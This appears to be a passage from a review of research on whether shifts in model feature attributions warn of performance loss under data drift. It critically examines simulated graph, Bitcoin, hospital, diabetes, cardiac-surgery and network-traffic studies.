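They conclude that a model without a backup gives no warning, but their figures include an exception. When A's nodes disappeared, 28 of the 30 runs gave a warning. These included all 18 models above the cutoff, so they must also have included 10 of the 12 below it. A strong backup makes a warning more likely but doesn't seem necessary.

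This check requires labels and knowledge of which pattern will fade. A cruder check measures the top feature's share of the total attribution. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, across 16 tasks, this share before deployment had a correlation of 0.853 with the later loss of coverage, compared with at most 0.19 for standard shift tests. This fits the idea that models with one dominant feature lack a backup, although the share predicts which models will fail and not when.

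Szandala and Raczkowski also report that the warning was longer when coverage took longer to collapse, with a correlation of 0.79 over 150 runs. Some of this correlation is automatic because both periods end when coverage collapses, so a later collapse lengthens both even if the alarm's timing is unrelated to the collapse.

A more serious problem is that none of the simulations lets A fade while B stays intact. The early alarm responds to the loss of A, so it would almost certainly go off in that case too, even though the model would still be accurate. This would be a false alarm under the definition of harmful shift that Podkopaev and Ramdas use. How many early warnings are false therefore depends on how often B fades too, which can't be estimated from simulations where both always fade.

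### Entropy and structural monitors

To compare the channels with other monitors, Szandala and Raczkowski tried several thresholds for each and used the most sensitive one that raised no false alarms in the 30 harmless runs. Two of the other monitors use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples. One applies it to the number of connections per node, and the other to the network's internal summary of each graph. The table shows median warning times in steps. The first column covers all five harmful drifts in the previous table, including the sudden one.

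| Monitor | All five drifts | A's edges thin out | A's edges move | Alarms when background density rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass channel | 3 | 14 | −10 | 0% |
| Distributional channel | −0.5 | 4 | 4 | 93% |
| Both channels | 5 | 10 | 4 | 93% |
| Connections per node | 8 | 9 | 22 | 100% |
| Internal summary | 0 | 13 | −13 | 97% |
| Attributions of individual edges | 10.5 | 22 | 25 | 0% |

Counting connections, which doesn't involve the model, gave a longer warning than the two role-based channels combined and caught every case of rising background density. But with the default threshold, it raised a false alarm in 87% of the harmless runs.

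Monitoring the attributions of individual edges, corrected for how often each edge is present, gave the longest warning. This method can't handle graphs whose nodes change identity, but tabular features keep theirs, so it is the closest of these monitors to explanation shift on tabular data.

Szandala and Raczkowski also monitored the model's average entropy, a confidence signal. It never triggered a warning before coverage fell, whatever the threshold. They plot this result but don't report the numbers, so it isn't clear how late the warnings came.

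Measuring harm by coverage puts entropy at a disadvantage. With a threshold of 0.018, coverage falls as soon as the model gives correct classes less than 98.2% probability, and entropy rises for the same reason, so it has little chance of giving an earlier warning. Szandala and Raczkowski call coverage stricter than accuracy because confidence falls before predictions change. If so, entropy might well have given a warning before the error rate rose.

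On graphs of 100 nodes, the threshold rose to 0.132 and the mass channel still gave a median warning of 17.5 steps when A's nodes disappeared, so its warning doesn't depend on an extremely strict threshold. But the comparison with entropy comes from the 25-node graphs.

### Bitcoin transactions

The next test used Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin transactions, some labelled licit or illicit. The model classified each transaction from the network of payments around it. Szandala and Raczkowski first removed the best-connected neighbour from a growing share of these networks. They then gave illicit transactions the features of licit ones, as a fraudster trying to avoid detection might.

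The mass channel raised an alarm in all 15 runs with drift and in none of the 15 without. The model's error clearly rose in 14 runs, and the median warning time was 27 steps. Monitoring connections per node gave a warning time of 32 steps but raised false alarms in two runs without drift. The distributional channel gave a warning time of 30 steps, with three false alarms.

This test defined harm as a rise in error because coverage of illicit transactions could hardly fall. The threshold for the illicit class was at least 0.99 in 14 of the 15 runs, so nearly every prediction set included "illicit". The published results for this test don't include entropy, although a rise in error would have been a fairer standard for judging it.

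The 27 steps mainly reflect the experiment's schedule. Removing a neighbour doesn't cause illicit transactions to imitate licit ones. The alarm responded to the first change, but most of the harm came from a separate change the experimenters had scheduled for later.

The original data contain a real failure. A darknet market shut down at step 43, and illicit transactions looked different afterwards. Neither attribution channel raised an alarm in any of 15 runs, nor did a monitor of how often the model predicted "illicit". Even in these runs, Szandala and Raczkowski used labels to keep the mix of licit and illicit transactions constant, which a deployed monitor couldn't do.

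They explain the miss by the suddenness of the shutdown, which left no time for a warning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attribution channels also missed an earlier decline. With a separate threshold for each class, coverage of illicit transactions collapsed in 14 of the 15 runs, a median of three steps before the shutdown.

With a single threshold for both classes, even an owner with labels would have missed the failure. After the shutdown, overall coverage was 93.2%, slightly higher than before, while coverage of illicit transactions was 8.3%.

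### Hospital data

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a test on a natural shift with real outcomes. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a boosted-tree model to predict which emergency patients at Southampton General Hospital would be admitted, using about 40,000 visits from before the pandemic. For each later week, they tracked the model's AUC and the average size of each feature's Shapley value as a share of the total.

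In March 2020, respiration rate and mode of arrival became more important to the model's predictions. The AUC did not drop by a statistically significant amount in the first weeks of the pandemic. It fell later, from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that tracking Shapley values could prompt retraining before performance gets much worse.

The order of events fits an early warning, but the study sets no alarm threshold, so it doesn't measure when an alarm would have gone off. A small drop in AUC is also hard to detect among one week's patients, so the model may have begun to get worse before the drop became significant. And respiration rate had already become more important in December 2019, probably because of flu, while the model's performance was stable. A threshold low enough to catch the change in March might have raised a false alarm in December.

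The drop was also modest. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports an AUC that varied between 0.844 and 0.887 over six years of the same task in a different population.

Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, compared attributions with errors under simulated faults. Their model warns people with type 1 diabetes that their blood glucose may fall too low within the hour. When they raised every sensor reading by 20 mg/dL, the model missed clearly more of these episodes. At this offset, the share of the past week spent with low glucose became clearly more important to the model, although feature importance showed no obvious trend across offsets of different sizes. When people wore their sensors less often, features based on a full week of readings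 became more important, but performance dropped clearly only when sensors were worn less than a tenth of the time. A rise in the importance of a week-long feature could therefore accompany either a dangerous fault or a mostly harmless change. Random noise in the readings changed both the attributions and the errors.

Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, studied 227,087 heart operations in the UK. They trained models on data from 2012 to 2016 to predict deaths in hospital, then tracked the models monthly from 2017 to 2019. In three periods, feature importance changed sharply at the same time as performance dropped, not before. Dong and colleagues recalculated importance by cross-validation within each month. This normally means refitting the model to that month's outcomes, which a monitor without labels couldn't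 do.

### Other studies over time

Hemachandran and Vijay Anand (2026) make the most direct claim of early warning on tabular data in *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI*. They divided network traffic records into ten windows and introduced a sudden drift at the fifth. They report that Shapley values had shifted by the third window, two windows before accuracy fell.

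The shift at the third window can't be a response to a drift that began at the fifth. Accuracy was also falling from the start, and the random forest's, for instance, had dropped from 99.22% to 98.54% by the third window. Hemachandran and Vijay Anand trained a new model for each window, so the attributions could have changed because the model did. The result therefore isn't evidence that a fixed model's attributions give early warning. They also describe an index that Lu and colleagues published in 2025, which uses only a classifier's confidence and detects sudden drift before the error rate changes. Entropy did not show this kind of lead over coverage.

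*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) reports a case where performance fell while the attributions kept almost the same overall structure. A fixed fraud model's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks fraud above normal payments, fell by 46% over four successive periods. The share of attribution belonging to the top five features fell only from 0.18 to 0.17. But this share can stay the same if five different features take over, so a drift detector that compares whole attribution vectors might still have detected a change.

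*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. Coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May, while the attribution profile hardly changed. However, the profile for this linear model comes from the model's weights and not from the new messages, so it would stay the same for a fixed model whatever people wrote. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether explanation shift would have given a warning.
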